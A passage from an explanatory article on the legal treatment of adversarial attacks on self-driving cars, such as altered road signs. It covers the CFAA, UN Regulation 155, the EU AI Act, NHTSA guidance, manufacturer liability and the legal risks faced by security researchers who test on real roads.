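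A poster that stopped robotaxis would leave even less evidence of damage, since nobody would have to clean the cars. Colorado, like most states, makes it an offence to obstruct a road even if nothing is damaged. The Denver man also blocked the cars' way, but a poster on someone's own wall would not itself block the road.

This gap is the best argument for reading the CFAA broadly. Its definition of loss includes the cost of responding to an offence and revenue lost when service is interrupted, the kinds of cost Waymo described. Victims can also sue under the Act, but a company would usually need at least $5,000 of losses within a year, or a threat to public safety. It would first have to persuade a court that a false sign is a transmission that damages a computer, which an egg plainly isn't.

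### What makers must do

None of the main rules for manufacturers clearly requires a car to handle altered signs correctly. UN Regulation 155, which the EU and Japan apply to new cars, requires carmakers to run a certified system for managing cybersecurity risks and to show that they have assessed the risks to each type of vehicle. Its examples of threats include fake messages and false satellite-navigation signals, but it is mostly about attacks on a vehicle's electronics and data connections, so a carmaker could argue that it doesn't cover a sticker on a sign. It also includes no test of whether a car can read a sign with stickers on it.

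Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be resilient against attack, explicitly including measures against adversarial examples where appropriate. This covers some uses of face recognition but doesn't directly cover cars, which the Act leaves to the EU's existing vehicle approval rules. The European Commission has to take the article into account when it writes new technical rules for cars, so carmakers may face a similar duty later.

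In the United States, the road-safety regulator NHTSA advised manufacturers in its 2022 cybersecurity guidance to consider altered road signs and inputs that trigger false detections. This is the most direct official recognition of the threat to cars, but the advice is voluntary. NHTSA can order a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable safety risk, so it could in principle recall a car that stickers reliably fooled.

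Calo and colleagues also suggested going through the Federal Trade Commission, which has repeatedly acted against companies with poor data security. They thought it could treat a product that is too easy to trick as an unfair practice. They admitted a tension in asking regulators to treat tricking a machine as a security failure while urging prosecutors not to treat it as hacking. The tension seems tolerable, since companies can have a duty to prevent things that aren't crimes, such as accidents.

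People injured in a crash could also sue the manufacturer, though not under the CFAA, which rules out claims for negligent design. In 2018 Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues thought it uncertain whether an ordinary negligence or product claim would succeed. Courts had generally not held software companies liable for attacks on their products, and no industry standard existed for judging whether a developer had been careless about adversarial examples. There is still no such standard for road signs, but manufacturers would now find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack, because Tesla and Mobileye have known about the taped speed-limit sign since 2019.

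### Researchers who test on real roads

David O'Hair, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, told the Berkeley Technology Law Journal that the legal risk to researchers was one of the main reasons for it. The CFAA has no exception for research, but US copyright law has exceptions for encryption research and security testing. Those exceptions matter to anyone who extracts a car's software, as Tencent's lab did.

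Some of the legal risk has since fallen. *Van Buren* narrowed the access offence, as Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues had predicted in 2020. They argued that this would improve security, because companies could no longer use their terms of service to deter testers, and malicious attackers ignore those terms anyway. In 2022 the Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, which it defined as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. A researcher who puts up an altered sign doesn't access a computer in the *Van Buren* sense, so the definition doesn't quite fit, although a prosecutor would probably still follow the policy's intent.

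The policy does not bind state prosecutors or private companies. In November 2024 Virginia's Supreme Court interpreted the state's computer-fraud law so broadly that any unauthorised use of a computer could be a crime, according to *Virginia Supreme Court Expands Computer Crime Law* (Geiger and Chopra). Companies can still bring civil claims under the CFAA. *Shooting the Messenger* (Pfefferkorn, 2022) examines the risk that a company will count the cost of fixing a flaw as a loss caused by the researcher who reported it. The Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic (2024) warns researchers outside the United States that appearing to break the CFAA may cause them trouble, even though American laws are not directly enforceable abroad.

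Fraud law is a less familiar risk. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler, 2025) describes a plan to test online age checks with simple disguises and various identity cards. The researchers designed the study to avoid unauthorised access, then found that presenting false information, especially with government identity documents, was the harder legal problem. This risk is greater in tests of face recognition than in tests of road signs, because a test sign is not meant to get money or property from anyone.

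For experiments on roads, ordinary traffic law is probably the bigger problem. Laws against defacing signs generally have no exception for research, and a researcher whose altered sign caused a crash could face the same charges as a vandal. Researchers are safest using their own signs on closed ground, as the Harman group did at its desert test range and Wang and colleagues did on their car-park roof. They can rent or buy the cars, so they don't need the manufacturer's permission, though a rental contract may forbid such tests.

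Researchers who want to test a robotaxi do not have that option. The operators don't sell their cars, and altering a sign on a public street could break the law and endanger passengers and other road users. Outsiders therefore need the company's cooperation, which may be one reason all the product tests described earlier used cars that need a human driver.
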